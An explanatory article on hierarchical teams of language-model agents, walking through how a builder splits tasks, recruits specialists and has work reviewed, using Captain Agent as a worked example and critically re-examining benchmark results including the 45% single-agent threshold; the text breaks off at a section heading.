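# Hierarchical teams of language-model agents: splitting tasks, recruiting specialists and reviewing the team's work

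## What a team with a builder and a reviewer is

A hierarchical team of language-model agents is a group in which one agent, the builder, takes charge of a task, hands parts of it to the others and decides what to do with the results. The builder brings in specialists, has their work reviewed, and changes the team or its instructions if the work is wrong. Researchers published the first designs of this kind in 2023. By 2026, companies were marketing models for the builder's role. One of the strongest public models can coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, or even more than a thousand, according to its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

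### Models, agents and tokens

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in response to the text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. By itself, it gives one reply and stops.

An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks again. In the notation of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an agent with history h chooses an action α = π(h), the environment returns an observation o = E(α), and the program appends the pair (α, o) to h before the next step. The actions are calls to tools. A tool is any program, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a file editor, that the model can start by writing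 a request in an agreed format.

An agent's role, such as "searcher" or "analyst", comes mostly from the system message it starts with. *Adaptive In-conversation Team Building for Language Model Agents* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines this message as a profile that sets the agent's persona and its task-specific instructions. Two specialists on the same team often run on the same model and differ only in their system messages and tools.

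All of this text has to fit in the model's context window, which holds the text that the model can refer to while it writes a reply, as well as the reply itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for one leading model, the length of several long books, with at most 922,000 tokens of input. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, says that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot. Standing instructions use up some of the window before any work begins. In an illustration from the documentation of its coding agent, Anthropic puts the system message at 4,200 tokens.

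Much of the case for a team is that each worker starts with a nearly empty context window, which holds its own instructions and its brief but not the forty web pages that another worker had to read. But the worker also lacks anything the builder leaves out of the brief. Kim and colleagues call this loss a coordination tax, because a team has to compress its findings into messages, while a single agent keeps one continuous record of everything.

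A team also costs money. Providers charge by the token, and OpenAI bills input, cached input and output tokens at separate rates. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program sends the whole history again at every step. For an agent with 50,000 tokens of history, a step that produces a 1,000-token reply costs 40 cents for reading and 4 cents for writing. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text it has stored from an earlier call, so caching can cut the 40 cents to one. This discount doesn't apply the first time an agent reads a message. If a worker sends a 2,000-token finding to three other agents, the team pays once for the writing and three times, at the full rate, for the reading.

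### The loop

Suppose a town council wants a report on whether to replace its 40 diesel buses with electric ones. The builder first splits the task into finding the running costs, calculating the saving, and checking the result. It then recruits a searcher with a web tool for the first part, an analyst with a code interpreter for the second, and a checker that takes no part in producing the figures. Each receives a brief.

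The searcher returns costs of €0.60 per kilometre for diesel and €0.35 for electricity. The analyst multiplies the difference by 60,000 kilometres a year and by 40 buses, and reports a saving of €600,000 a year. In the review, the checker opens the searcher's source and finds that the electricity figure comes from a summer trial, when the buses were not heated.

To revise, the builder could recruit a battery specialist, but it makes the simpler change of asking the searcher for winter figures as well. The second search finds €0.50 per kilometre for the four cold months. This raises the yearly average to €0.40 and cuts the saving to €480,000. The builder accepts this result and writes the report. If the checker had objected again, the team would have gone through another round, up to a limit the designer sets in advance.

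The steps are splitting the task, recruiting specialists, doing the work, reviewing it and revising it. Designs differ in who performs each step and in how much the builder may change during revision.

### Judging the answer and judging the teamwork

The checker in the bus example judges an answer against the sources. Its verdict would be the same whether one agent or ten had produced the answer.

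A reviewer can also judge how the team worked together, but it needs the transcript to do so. Song and colleagues built such a reviewer, which they call a reflector, into their system Captain Agent. It reads the workers' whole conversation, summarises it, looks for disputes and sends the builder a report. They added it because workers that disagree can argue until they run out of rounds, often because the builder's instruction was ambiguous. In the bus example, such a reviewer might find that the analyst requested winter figures twice, that the searcher sent none, and that the analyst went ahead with the summer figure. The builder could then correct the fault without having to guess where it lay, as it would if it knew only that the total was wrong.

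A reviewer that reads the transcript for disputes will miss errors that nobody disputed, though. If the searcher, the analyst and everyone else accept the summer figure without comment, the reviewer will approve the wrong number. A team may well need both kinds of review. One agent can do both, but its instructions have to spell out both.

Kim and colleagues class self-reflection, in which an agent rereads its own draft, as single-agent work because everything still happens inside one loop with one history.

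### Five arrangements

Experiments on whether teams help usually compare five ways of organising the work. The commonly used definitions come from a study by Kim and colleagues, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Who puts the result together | Model calls, roughly |
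|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nobody | The agent | k |
| Independent | Nobody, until all hand in their output | A final step that joins the outputs | n × k |
| Centralised | The builder with each worker | The builder | r × n × k |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The group, by consensus | d × n × k |
| Hybrid | The builder with each worker, and workers with one another | The builder | (r + p) × n × k |

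In the last column, k is the number of steps each agent takes, n the number of agents besides the builder, r the number of rounds the builder runs, d the number of debate rounds and p the number of rounds of talk between peers. With ten steps, three agents, two rounds of building or debate and one of peer talk, the values are 10, 30, 60, 60 and 90. These counts show how each arrangement grows without a limit on its total budget. In their own experiments, Kim and colleagues kept the total budget constant by giving each member of a team fewer steps.

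The number of links between agents also grows at different rates in the two arrangements. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a plain-language account of the study, describes the centralised arrangement as a hub with spokes and the decentralised one as a mesh. Ten peers that all talk to one another need 90 one-way links, while a builder with nine workers needs 18.

In the bus example, a single agent would search, calculate and check by itself. Independent agents would work in parallel without seeing one another's findings, and a final step would combine the results. Decentralised agents would share their figures and argue until they agreed. The centralised team is the one described above, and it becomes hybrid if the analyst can question the searcher directly.

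Studies use the label "independent" for different things. In Kim and colleagues' version, the final step only joins the outputs, with no vote or comparison. They chose this so that any gain would come from parallel work alone. *Agents that Matter* (2026) borrows the same four team layouts but has its independent team return the first attempt that succeeds, which is a much more lenient rule because one success among several attempts is enough.

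Hierarchical teams are the centralised and hybrid arrangements. They differ from other teams mainly in who directs the work, not in who messages whom, a distinction Kim and colleagues draw between coordination and communication. The builder splits the task and tracks progress, even if the workers also talk to one another. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes the strict form as an established practical pattern. In it, workers do nothing until a central controller assigns them a subtask, and the plan is a graph showing which subtasks depend on which others. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a looser form, in which agents at the top set the strategy and lower agents have some freedom in how they carry it out. Captain Agent takes the looser form, since its workers solve each subtask in their own group chat.

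Real products are more complex than any of the five. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists six recurring layouts and finds that production systems typically combine two or three. It lists hierarchies with several levels, in which a worker can create its own workers, as a separate layout. Kim and colleagues' centralised team has one builder and one layer beneath it, so their measurements are only indirect evidence about deeper hierarchies.

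### Static and adaptive teams

A static team keeps the same members throughout a task, while an adaptive team can change its members or their instructions between steps.

Song and colleagues argue for recruiting members as the task proceeds rather than fixing the team at the start. A static team must include every kind of expertise the task will need at any point, so it grows with the difficulty of the task, and the descriptions of its members lengthen the text each agent has to read. Agents with overlapping skills join in where they have nothing to add. If the task takes an unexpected turn, the team cannot add the specialist it now lacks. The argument is plausible, but recruiting also takes model calls, and every new member starts without the history. Captain Agent reduces the number of calls by storing teams it has already built, so the builder can reuse them with new instructions.

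A team is static, not adaptive, when its builder never changes the list of specialists after writing it, even if the builder writes a new list for each task.

### The designs of 2023 and 2024

Researchers developed the ideas above within about a year, mostly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The systems built on them matter today because they introduced the parts of such teams, but their scores are out of date.

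*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a general framework that treats any application as a conversation among agents. An agent can be backed by a language model, a tool or a human, and the developer can either fix the order of speakers or let a manager choose the next one as the conversation proceeds.

In *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), a recruiter writes descriptions of the experts, the experts decide together what to do and then act, and an evaluator compares the outcome with the goal. If the outcome falls short, the feedback goes back to the recruiter, which can change the group. The team is therefore adaptive, and its reviewer judges the answer. On a standard set of programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved 83.5%, the full loop with a single agent making the decisions solved 87.2%, and the loop with a group solved 89.0%, so about two-thirds of the gain came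 without any group discussion.

*AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had a planner draft a list of agents and a plan of steps, and had two reviewers, called observers, examine these drafts before any work began. The first looked for missing tools or descriptions, agents poorly matched to the task, and redundant or missing roles. The second checked that every step had an agent responsible for it and that the steps together were enough to finish the job. During the work, a third observer assigned tasks, verified results and could alter the plan, so the team's members came from the draft but their instructions could still change.

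DyLAN, introduced by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, added selection by performance. It first runs a trial in which agents rate one another's contributions, and keeps the best agents. During the task, a separate model ranks the remaining agents and drops the weakest. Work stops early once more than two-thirds of the agents agree. The team has peers and a ranker but no builder, and it adapts only by removing agents. DyLAN raised GPT-3.5's score on code generation from 73.2% to 82.9%, but used nearly 17 model calls per problem, compared with one for a single agent.

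*Agents Meet OKR* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) made the splitting recursive with OKR-Agent, a system based on the "objectives and key results" used in corporate planning. A leading agent sets objectives and breaks each into key results, and each key result gets its own agent, which may divide its share further. Each agent also has a one-sentence criterion, and the review at each stage applies the criteria of all the agents before it, so that a late change does not spoil an earlier part. The evidence was thin, with thirty people rating storyboards for short videos. They preferred OKR-Agent's storyboards to a rival system's overall, by 3.37 to 3.00, but found its stories slightly less plausible.

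Meta-prompting (Suzgun and Kalai, 2024), the last of the six, uses one model as a "conductor" that calls on experts, which are the same model with fresh instructions. An expert sees only what the conductor passes on and cannot contact other experts, so the arrangement is almost fully centralised. The conductor creates experts as it needs them, either to solve part of the problem or to criticise an earlier answer, so a reviewer is created in the same way as any other expert. GPT-4 did 17.1% better with this method than with a plain prompt, averaged over the tasks tested and with a Python interpreter among the experts.

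## One full cycle, worked through: Captain Agent

Captain Agent performs all five steps of the loop, and its developers published its main prompts and logs of complete runs, so a reader can follow one task from the first instruction to the final answer. Song and colleagues posted the design in May 2024 and last revised their paper in March 2025. The software belongs to AG2, an open-source framework that shares its code with AutoGen. On releasing the software, AG2 (2024) grouped the steps into two phases, building a team for a subtask and then solving and reviewing the subtask. These phases repeat until the builder ends the task.

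An AG2 tutorial includes the log of a GPT-4o run in which a user asks for a group of experts to find Merriam-Webster's word of the day for 26 December 2024. A single web search can answer that, so the run doesn't show that a team is useful, but it does show each step and is short enough to check.

### From the task to a brief

The builder's system message gives it the role of managing a group of experts. It must first analyse the task's constraints and write a plan. It can then do a step itself, by reasoning or writing code, or call its only tool, which convenes a team. The call takes a group name and two texts, a list of roles to fill and a brief. The list must include a checker, and the developer sets the maximum number of roles. The brief describes the subtask and gives a plan, the output format, the conditions for completion and any results from earlier rounds. The builder may add information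 to what the user wrote but may not change it. It can convene only one group per reply.

In the logged run, the builder requests a linguist who knows etymology and usage trends, a researcher who knows online dictionaries, and a fact-checker. Its plan gives each one job, in that order, and its conditions require the team to verify that the word is Merriam-Webster's official choice. The linguist's job is to offer insights into "possible word trends around the date", which doesn't help the team look up a fact. The prompt limits the number of roles but gives the builder no reason to stay well below the limit.

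### Filling the roles

Captain Agent can draw on two libraries. The agent library holds stored agents, each with a name, a description and a system message. The tool library holds Python functions with their descriptions. To search them, an embedding model f turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system then compares the vector for each role rᵢ with the vector for every agent a and every tool t:

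- agents retrieved for role i = the k₁ agents with the highest cos(f(rᵢ), f(a))
- tools retrieved for role i = the k₂ tools with the highest cos(f(rᵢ), f(t))

Here cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As a simplified example, suppose each vector has only two numbers and a role's vector is (3, 4). An agent at (6, 8) would score 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, one at (4, 3) would score 24 / 25 = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) would score 0. With k₁ = 2, the first two go on the shortlist. By default, the AG2 software retrieves three agents per role and limits a team to five.

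This search always returns k₁ candidates, even if no agent in the library is suitable. If the library contained only mathematicians, the search would return three of them for the linguist's role. Song and colleagues therefore added a filter, a language model that reads the roles and the shortlisted agents' descriptions and names one agent for each role or answers "None".

For each "None", the system generates a new agent. A language model writes a name and a set of skills from the role's description, and the program combines these with standard instructions on solving tasks, writing code and taking part in a group chat to form the agent's system message. The system also condenses this message into a one-sentence description, retrieves matching tools, and stores the agent in the library for later tasks. The section on recruiting covers other ways that later systems create workers.

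In the sample run, the filter accepted one agent from the library, APIProcessing_Expert, and the system generated two more, Etymology_Expert and Linguistics_Expert. The builder had requested one linguist and one fact-checker, but the team ended up with two language specialists and no member whose name suggests fact-checking.

Generated agents can also keep details from the problem they were first created for. The library that Song and colleagues built contains a PythonProgramming_Expert whose system message is mostly about rocket physics.

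### The team's own conversation

The recruited agents meet in a group chat that is separate from the builder's conversation with the user. The builder reads only the report on this chat, which keeps its context short. At each turn, another language model, the chat manager, uses the conversation so far and the agents' one-sentence descriptions to pick the next speaker. When a worker writes code, the program runs it and posts the output in the chat. According to AG2's *Configurations in nested_config*, the chat stops after ten rounds unless the developer sets another limit.

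Workers use the tools by importing them into their own programs, so one script can combine several. Song and colleagues show this with a question about which species of bird appears in a BBC Earth video. One worker searches the web for the video, another fetches its subtitles, and the team correctly identifies a rockhopper penguin. In a similar example from a notebook by Liu, Song and colleagues, the team correctly reports a character's one-word reply in a video clip.

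The dictionary team runs only one search, in which Linguistics_Expert finds "menorah" for 26 December, along with entries for other days, such as "delectation" for the 23rd. APIProcessing_Expert restates the result and says it should be reliable, but recommends comparing it with a statement from Merriam-Webster. Etymology_Expert also recommends checking the official website and asks whether to continue or finish. Linguistics_Expert then declares the word verified, saying that all members agree, and ends the conversation, although nobody has looked up a second source.

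### The reviewer's report

When the chat ends, the reviewer receives the transcript and fills in a form with six headings: the task, the results, the reasons for the results, contradictions or issues in the conversation, whether a double-check is needed (yes or no), and additional information such as file paths and code. It is instructed to mark "yes" and give a detailed reason if it finds non-trivial contradictions or issues.

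Song and colleagues intend this reviewer to detect disputes. Unlike self-reflection, it does not refine the solution, because its form has no heading for a better answer and it has no tools to look for one. If it answers "yes", a new round of work starts, in which the builder and the team do any refining.

The builder must order a double-check when the reviewer has marked "yes" or when a result differs from an earlier one. It reconvenes the group under the same name and asks it to reason backwards from the answer to the conditions of the task. The workers have no memory of the first conversation, so the builder has to paste the earlier results and code into the new brief. If one worker in the sample run had misread the search output and insisted on "delectation", the reviewer should have marked "yes". The builder would then have sent both candidate words and the search output back to the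 group, with the instruction to trace each word to its date.

The reviewer wrote that the conversation had no substantial errors, that the team had verified the information "through available data", and that no double-check was needed. The builder then gave the user the answer as verified. "Menorah" was very probably right, since the search output quoted the dictionary's own entry. But the builder had required a check against reliable sources, and it accepted the reviewer's claim of a check as enough.

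A second run in the same tutorial produced an error that the reviewer could not catch. The task was to summarise AG2's own website. This time a worker did check the summary against the text of the page, point by point, and confirmed all six points. However, the page lists a design studio, a marketplace and scaling tools under the heading "Roadmap", which suggests that they were plans, while the summary presents them as things that users can already do. Both the worker who wrote the summary and the worker who checked it missed the heading, so the reviewer found no dispute to report and again answered "No" on its form. The sections on setting up reviewers and on wrong verdicts cover later research on approvals of this kind.

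### Scores with GPT-4 models

The main results use a GPT-4 version from January 2024, so these scores are out of date. They are still worth examining because Captain Agent remains a standard example of an adaptive team and the same weaknesses recur in newer comparisons.

Song and colleagues tested Captain Agent on competition mathematics, short programming problems, questions about data files, and college-level chemistry and physics. Every method ran on the same model with the same task instructions. The main baseline was a two-agent AutoGen set-up in which an assistant writes code and an executor runs it, so the pair is close to a single agent with a code interpreter.

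| Scenario | Problems listed | One prompt | Two-agent set-up | Captain Agent | Captain Agent's lead over the pair, in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 196 | 51.53% | 74.49% | 77.55% | 6 |
| Programming | 164 | 84.76% | 93.90% | 96.95% | 5 |
| Data analysis | 257 | 6.61% | 82.88% | 88.32% | 14 |
| Chemistry | 41 | 39.02% | 60.98% | 65.85% | 2 |
| Physics | 34 | 31.25% | 43.75% | 53.12% | 3 |
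| Average, weighted by size | | 40.98% | 79.89% | 84.25% | |

The average counts every problem equally, so data analysis makes up more than a third of it. Data analysis also accounts for almost half of Captain Agent's lead of 30 problems, and for most of the gap between the single prompt and the other two methods. A model that answers once and can't run code can't open a data file. It solved 17 of the 257 data analysis problems, while the pair solved 213. Most of the increase from 41% to 84% therefore came from being able to run code, and the team added another four points.

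The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, an improvement of 21.94% in average accuracy. This is the mean of Captain Agent's leads over three rivals: 40.78 points over meta-prompting, 20.67 over AutoAgents and 4.36 over the pair. Song and colleagues rebuilt the first two inside AutoGen, the second because they found its official version unstable. Their version of meta-prompting solved 19.51% of the programming problems, while the same model with one plain prompt solved 84.76%. A drop that large probably means that their version failed to deliver its code in the form the test required. The comparison with meta-prompting accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 21.94% figure.

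Song and colleagues also conclude that diverse experts draw out specialised knowledge that a fixed system message does not. They cite the science results, where both Captain Agent and AutoAgents did better on average than the pair. But AutoAgents and the pair tied in chemistry and differed by two problems in physics.

Some of the science percentages do not match the number of problems listed. With 34 physics problems, 17 right answers would give 50.00% and 18 would give 52.94%, so 53.12% is impossible. That score is 17 out of 32, and the other physics scores in the table fit 32 as well. The scores for DyLAN and AgentVerse seem to fit 33 chemistry and 43 physics problems, where the paper lists 41 and 34. If so, those two systems were tested on a different set of problems, and their science scores cannot be ranked against the others.

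On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, Captain Agent answered 67 of 165 questions correctly (40.60%). The best rival on the public leaderboard, a three-agent AutoGen team designed for GAIA, answered 65 (39.39%). The rival's score came from the leaderboard and from a slightly older version of GPT-4, so the two-question gap is not evidence that either design is better. The result does show that a general system could match one built for the benchmark, once it had the right libraries.

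### Adaptive against static teams

To test the central idea, Song and colleagues made a version of Captain Agent that builds a team only once, at the start of each task, and has that team solve the whole problem. They compared this version with the original on small subsets.

| Scenario | Problems that the scores fit | Static team, right | Adaptive team, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17 | 11 | 14 |
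| Programming | 25 | 22 | 24 |
| Data analysis | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Chemistry | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Physics | 19 | 13 | 13 |

The adaptive team won four scenarios and tied the fifth, solving 80 of 100 problems in total to the static team's 72. If the two results came from independent samples, the eight-point difference would have a standard error of about six points, so chance could well produce a gap this large. Both teams faced the same problems, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the paper doesn't report the problem-by-problem results needed to calculate how much.

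The same system's scores also vary within the paper. In a separate comparison on the reduced sets, Captain Agent with the same model gets 11 physics and 13 chemistry problems right, where the table above has 13 and 10. Perhaps somebody swapped the two columns, since swapping them back would leave a difference of only one problem. The paper says the data-analysis subset has 25 problems, but the scores fit a subset of 20 in one comparison and 23 in the other. Discrepancies of one to three problems matter here because the effect under study is also one to three problems per scenario.

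Song and colleagues describe a static team that receives the whole problem at once and an adaptive team that also has a builder, which plans, hands over one subtask at a time and can order a second round. Even if the adaptive team clearly won, the gain could come from changing the members, the effect the experiment is meant to test, or from the planning and extra rounds.

### What the libraries contributed

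The largest effect in the paper comes from a different ablation, in which Song and colleagues removed the agent library, the tool library or both and reran GAIA.

| Agent library | Tool library | Score | Right, of 165 | Right at the middle level of difficulty, of 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 18.18% | 30 | 12 |
| Yes | No | 29.09% | 48 | 26 |
| No | Yes | 24.24% | 40 | 17 |
| Yes | Yes | 40.60% | 67 | 34 |

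Without either library, the builder, filter, team and reviewer together scored close to the weakest entries in the comparison, which got about 17%. Adding only the stored agents gave 18 more right answers, and adding only the tools gave 10, which is inconsistent with Song and colleagues' statement that agents and tools contributed equally. Adding both gave 37 more, which exceeds the sum of the separate gains, presumably because a worker with good instructions for browsing the web gets more out of a browsing tool.

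Song and colleagues filled the agent library by running Captain Agent on about 20 problems from each benchmark and keeping the agents it generated. The library held 541 agents, of which 540 were generated. The same problems were used for the ablations, and the main comparison included them too, because it used the complete benchmarks, except in mathematics. The leak is probably minor, because a stored agent holds a persona and general advice, not the answer to a problem. But it favours Captain Agent over outside systems that had no earlier run on those problems.

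The tools are a bigger reason for doubt, because Song and colleagues summarised the patterns in each benchmark and wrote functions by hand to suit them. The mathematical tools include one that reflects a point about the line y = x, one that adds up the factorials of a number's digits, and one that finds the value that makes a piecewise function continuous. The data-analysis tools compute correlations, test for outliers and measure skewness, which many of the benchmark's questions require. The paper describes Captain Agent as needing no task-specific prompt engineering, and the prompts are indeed general, but the task-specific engineering went into the tools. An organisation that wanted similar results would have to write tools for its own kind of task, and until it did, the 18.18% would be a better guide to what it could expect.

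### Weaker workers and the cost of the team

Song and colleagues also kept GPT-4 as the builder and gave the workers other models. On the 17 mathematics problems, GPT-4 workers got 14 right, Gemini 1.5 Pro workers 12, Llama 3 70B workers 9, and GPT-3.5 workers 6. GPT-4 had solved 9 with one plain prompt, so it did worse when it delegated the mathematics to GPT-3.5 workers than when it answered alone. On the 25 programming problems, GPT-3.5 workers did only slightly worse than GPT-4 workers, with 23 right answers against 24.

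In the reverse comparison, the team did better with a stronger model as the builder. With Llama 3 70B in every role, it got 8 mathematics and 20 programming problems right. With GPT-4 as the builder and Llama workers, it got 9 and 22, and its data-analysis score rose from 56.52% to 80.00%. The two data-analysis scores again seem to come from subsets of different sizes.

Captain Agent was the most expensive system in the comparison. With GPT-4 in every role, it cost about $105 to run on the reduced sets, while the two-agent set-up cost about $15. Captain Agent solved 81 of roughly 103 problems and the two-agent set-up solved 68, so each additional correct answer cost about $7. Song and colleagues name cost as the first limitation of their work and attribute it to the long conversations and profiles that every agent has to read.

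A version running entirely on the cheaper GPT-4o mini solved 75 of the problems for less than $2 in total. The paper doesn't include a run of the pair on GPT-4o mini, so the saving over the GPT-4 pair may come mostly from the newer model rather than the team. Song and colleagues also didn't match budgets in any of the comparisons. The pair could have tried every problem seven times for the price of one Captain Agent run. An equal-budget comparison, which a later section explains, would have shown how many of the 13 extra answers the pair could have found that way.

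## Deciding whether a task suits a team

In the sample run above, Captain Agent's builder convened three agents for a question that one web search could answer. Deciding whether a task needs a team therefore comes before splitting it or recruiting specialists. The most thorough evidence comes from the study by Kim and colleagues, of Google and MIT, which defined the five arrangements. It supports checking whether parts of the task can proceed without waiting for one another, and how often one agent already succeeds alone. The second check is much more useful for ruling out a team than for confirming that one would help.

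### How the study compared teams with one agent

Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one benchmark. The first 180 came from testing nine models in all five arrangements on four benchmarks. The models were from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged in general ability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 up to GPT-5. The other 80 came from testing eight models on two benchmarks added later, which is why Kim and Liu's January 2026 account reports only 180.

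Every arrangement had the same task prompts and tools. The single agent could take up to ten steps. In the centralised arrangement, a builder directed three workers for up to five rounds, and each worker could take three steps per round.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Tools | One agent | Builder and workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 50 | 5 | 0.349 | 0.631 | +80.8% |
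| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many web pages | 100 | 3 | 0.318 | 0.319 | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 100 | 16 | 0.629 | 0.621 | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 20 | 7 | 0.522 | 0.506 | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs at a computer's command line | 20 | 2 | 0.344 | 0.278 | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in a Minecraft world | 100 | 4 | 0.568 | 0.282 | −50.3% |

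The budgets were matched only loosely. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens (the tokens a model writes while it works towards an answer) per attempt in every arrangement. But by the limits above, three workers could take 45 steps between them while the single agent could take ten, and the builder-led team averaged 27.7 turns to the single agent's 7.2. That team's overall success rate was almost the same as the single agent's (0.463 against 0.466), but it got about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also point out that the study describes no token limit enforced during each attempt. The loose matching favours the teams, which makes their losses more convincing and their gains less so.

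Averaged over all six benchmarks and all four team arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but that average depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. If every combination of benchmark and team arrangement counts equally, the average would be a loss of about 15% without Finance Agent and a gain of about 10% without PlanCraft. On SWE-bench Verified, all four arrangements did between 2% and 15% worse than a single agent.

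### Why finance gained and Minecraft lost

The finance questions take a human expert 15 to 30 minutes. In Kim and colleagues' trace, the single agent searches the web for news of a merger, then searches company filings, then spends five more turns following leads one at a time and still gathers too little information. The builder gives one worker the regulatory news, another the filings and a third the effect on the company's operations, then combines their findings. No worker needs another's result to start.

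All four team arrangements outscored the single agent on these questions. Even independent agents, whose outputs are simply joined at the end, scored roughly 0.55, about 57% above the single agent. They achieved about seven-tenths of the builder-led team's gain without a builder.

Some of the teams' advantage may not come from teamwork. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an arrangement with more tool calls or longer transcripts also sees more information, so a comparison that lets both the arrangement and the information vary can't separate their effects. They tested five arrangements of one model on 100 forecasting questions, with the same tools and prompts and no web search. No difference between any two arrangements was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though a sample this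 small could have missed a modest effect. Still, the finance teams may have won partly because three workers read more documents than one, so someone with a similar task could first let a single agent search for longer.

The Minecraft trace is much shorter. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in two rows of three), moves the blocks to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The builder split this among three workers. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and the third crafted the wall. The lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third worker had useful work to do. The team used its budget on messages about a job with three short steps. On PlanCraft, every team arrangement scored lower than the single agent, and the independent one fell furthest, to 0.170.

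Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. Kim and colleagues score each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) are almost equal. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the relevant difference more exactly. They draw a run as a graph, linking steps that depend on each other, and look for links whose removal would split the graph. Workers tended to help where a few such links join otherwise separate pieces of work, while a single agent often did better on tightly connected runs. Agents can also do badly when they share connected work as peers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job this way.

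### Where the 45% threshold comes from

The study's best-known result is that adding agents stops paying once one agent alone scores above about 45%. Kim and colleagues derived this from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 scores, after rescaling every variable so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If P is the single agent's score and N is the logarithm of the number of agents, both rescaled, the two terms behind the threshold are

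0.040 × N − 0.236 × P × N

Raising N by one unit therefore changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236 × P. The change is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, a single-agent score 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to roughly 45%. When the single-agent score is higher than that, adding agents lowers the predicted score.

Both numbers are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the 0.236 held fixed, the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. If single-agent scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that range is almost 20 points wide.

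The evidence for the 0.236 estimate is weaker than it first appeared, because configurations on the same benchmark resemble one another and there are only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term's p-value, the chance of an estimate at least this large if the true effect were zero, rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They still regard saturation as their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remained significant as a separate term. But that term is positive, which means that every arrangement does better on tasks where a single agent scores well, and this doesn't show whether adding agents helps.

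The full equation, with 20 parameters, also predicts scores only slightly better than a version with just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Its cross-validated R², the share of the variation in scores it accounts for in configurations left out of the fit, is 0.373, compared with 0.360 for the simpler version. The full equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from the same six benchmarks, so the figure is not evidence about new kinds of task.

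As a further check, Kim and colleagues took 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench and asked whether the threshold correctly predicted a gain or a loss. It did in 15. However, the gain they counted was that of the best of the four team arrangements, each scored on 20 tasks, which gave chance four opportunities to produce one. Anyone considering a hierarchical team needs the result for the builder-led arrangement alone, and their published scores allow a recount:

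| Single agent's score | Pairings | Builder-led team better | Equal | Builder-led team worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or above | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Below 45% | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The recount leaves out Gemini 3 Flash, which appears in the results but not in the study's list of models. Its builder-led teams lost to the single agent on both benchmarks, where the single agent scored 80% and 60%. So the builder-led team lost every time the single agent was strong, and it helped only slightly more than half the time when the single agent was weak.

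A team's measured gain would tend to shrink as the single-agent score rises even if there were no real threshold. Suppose that one agent and a team both have a true success rate of 45%. On 20 tasks, the agent will sometimes score 30% by chance, which makes the team seem to help, and sometimes 60%, which makes it seem to hurt. Yang and Shi prove that if the true gain changes by β for each point of ability, the measured slope tends towards λβ − (1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that comes from real ability and not luck. With 20 tasks and success rates near one half, luck has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125. If real ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, its variance is 0.04, so λ is 0.04 / 0.0525, or about 0.76. Even with β at zero, the gain would then appear to shrink by about a quarter of a point for each extra point the single agent scores.

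There are independent reasons to expect strong agents to gain less. An agent that scores 80% can gain at most 20 points, and every needless message could make it fail tasks it would otherwise get right. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives a saturation point for hierarchies, near which extra layers or workers add little. The direction of the rule is therefore plausible, but little evidence supports the figure of 45.

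### Tools, overhead and amplified errors

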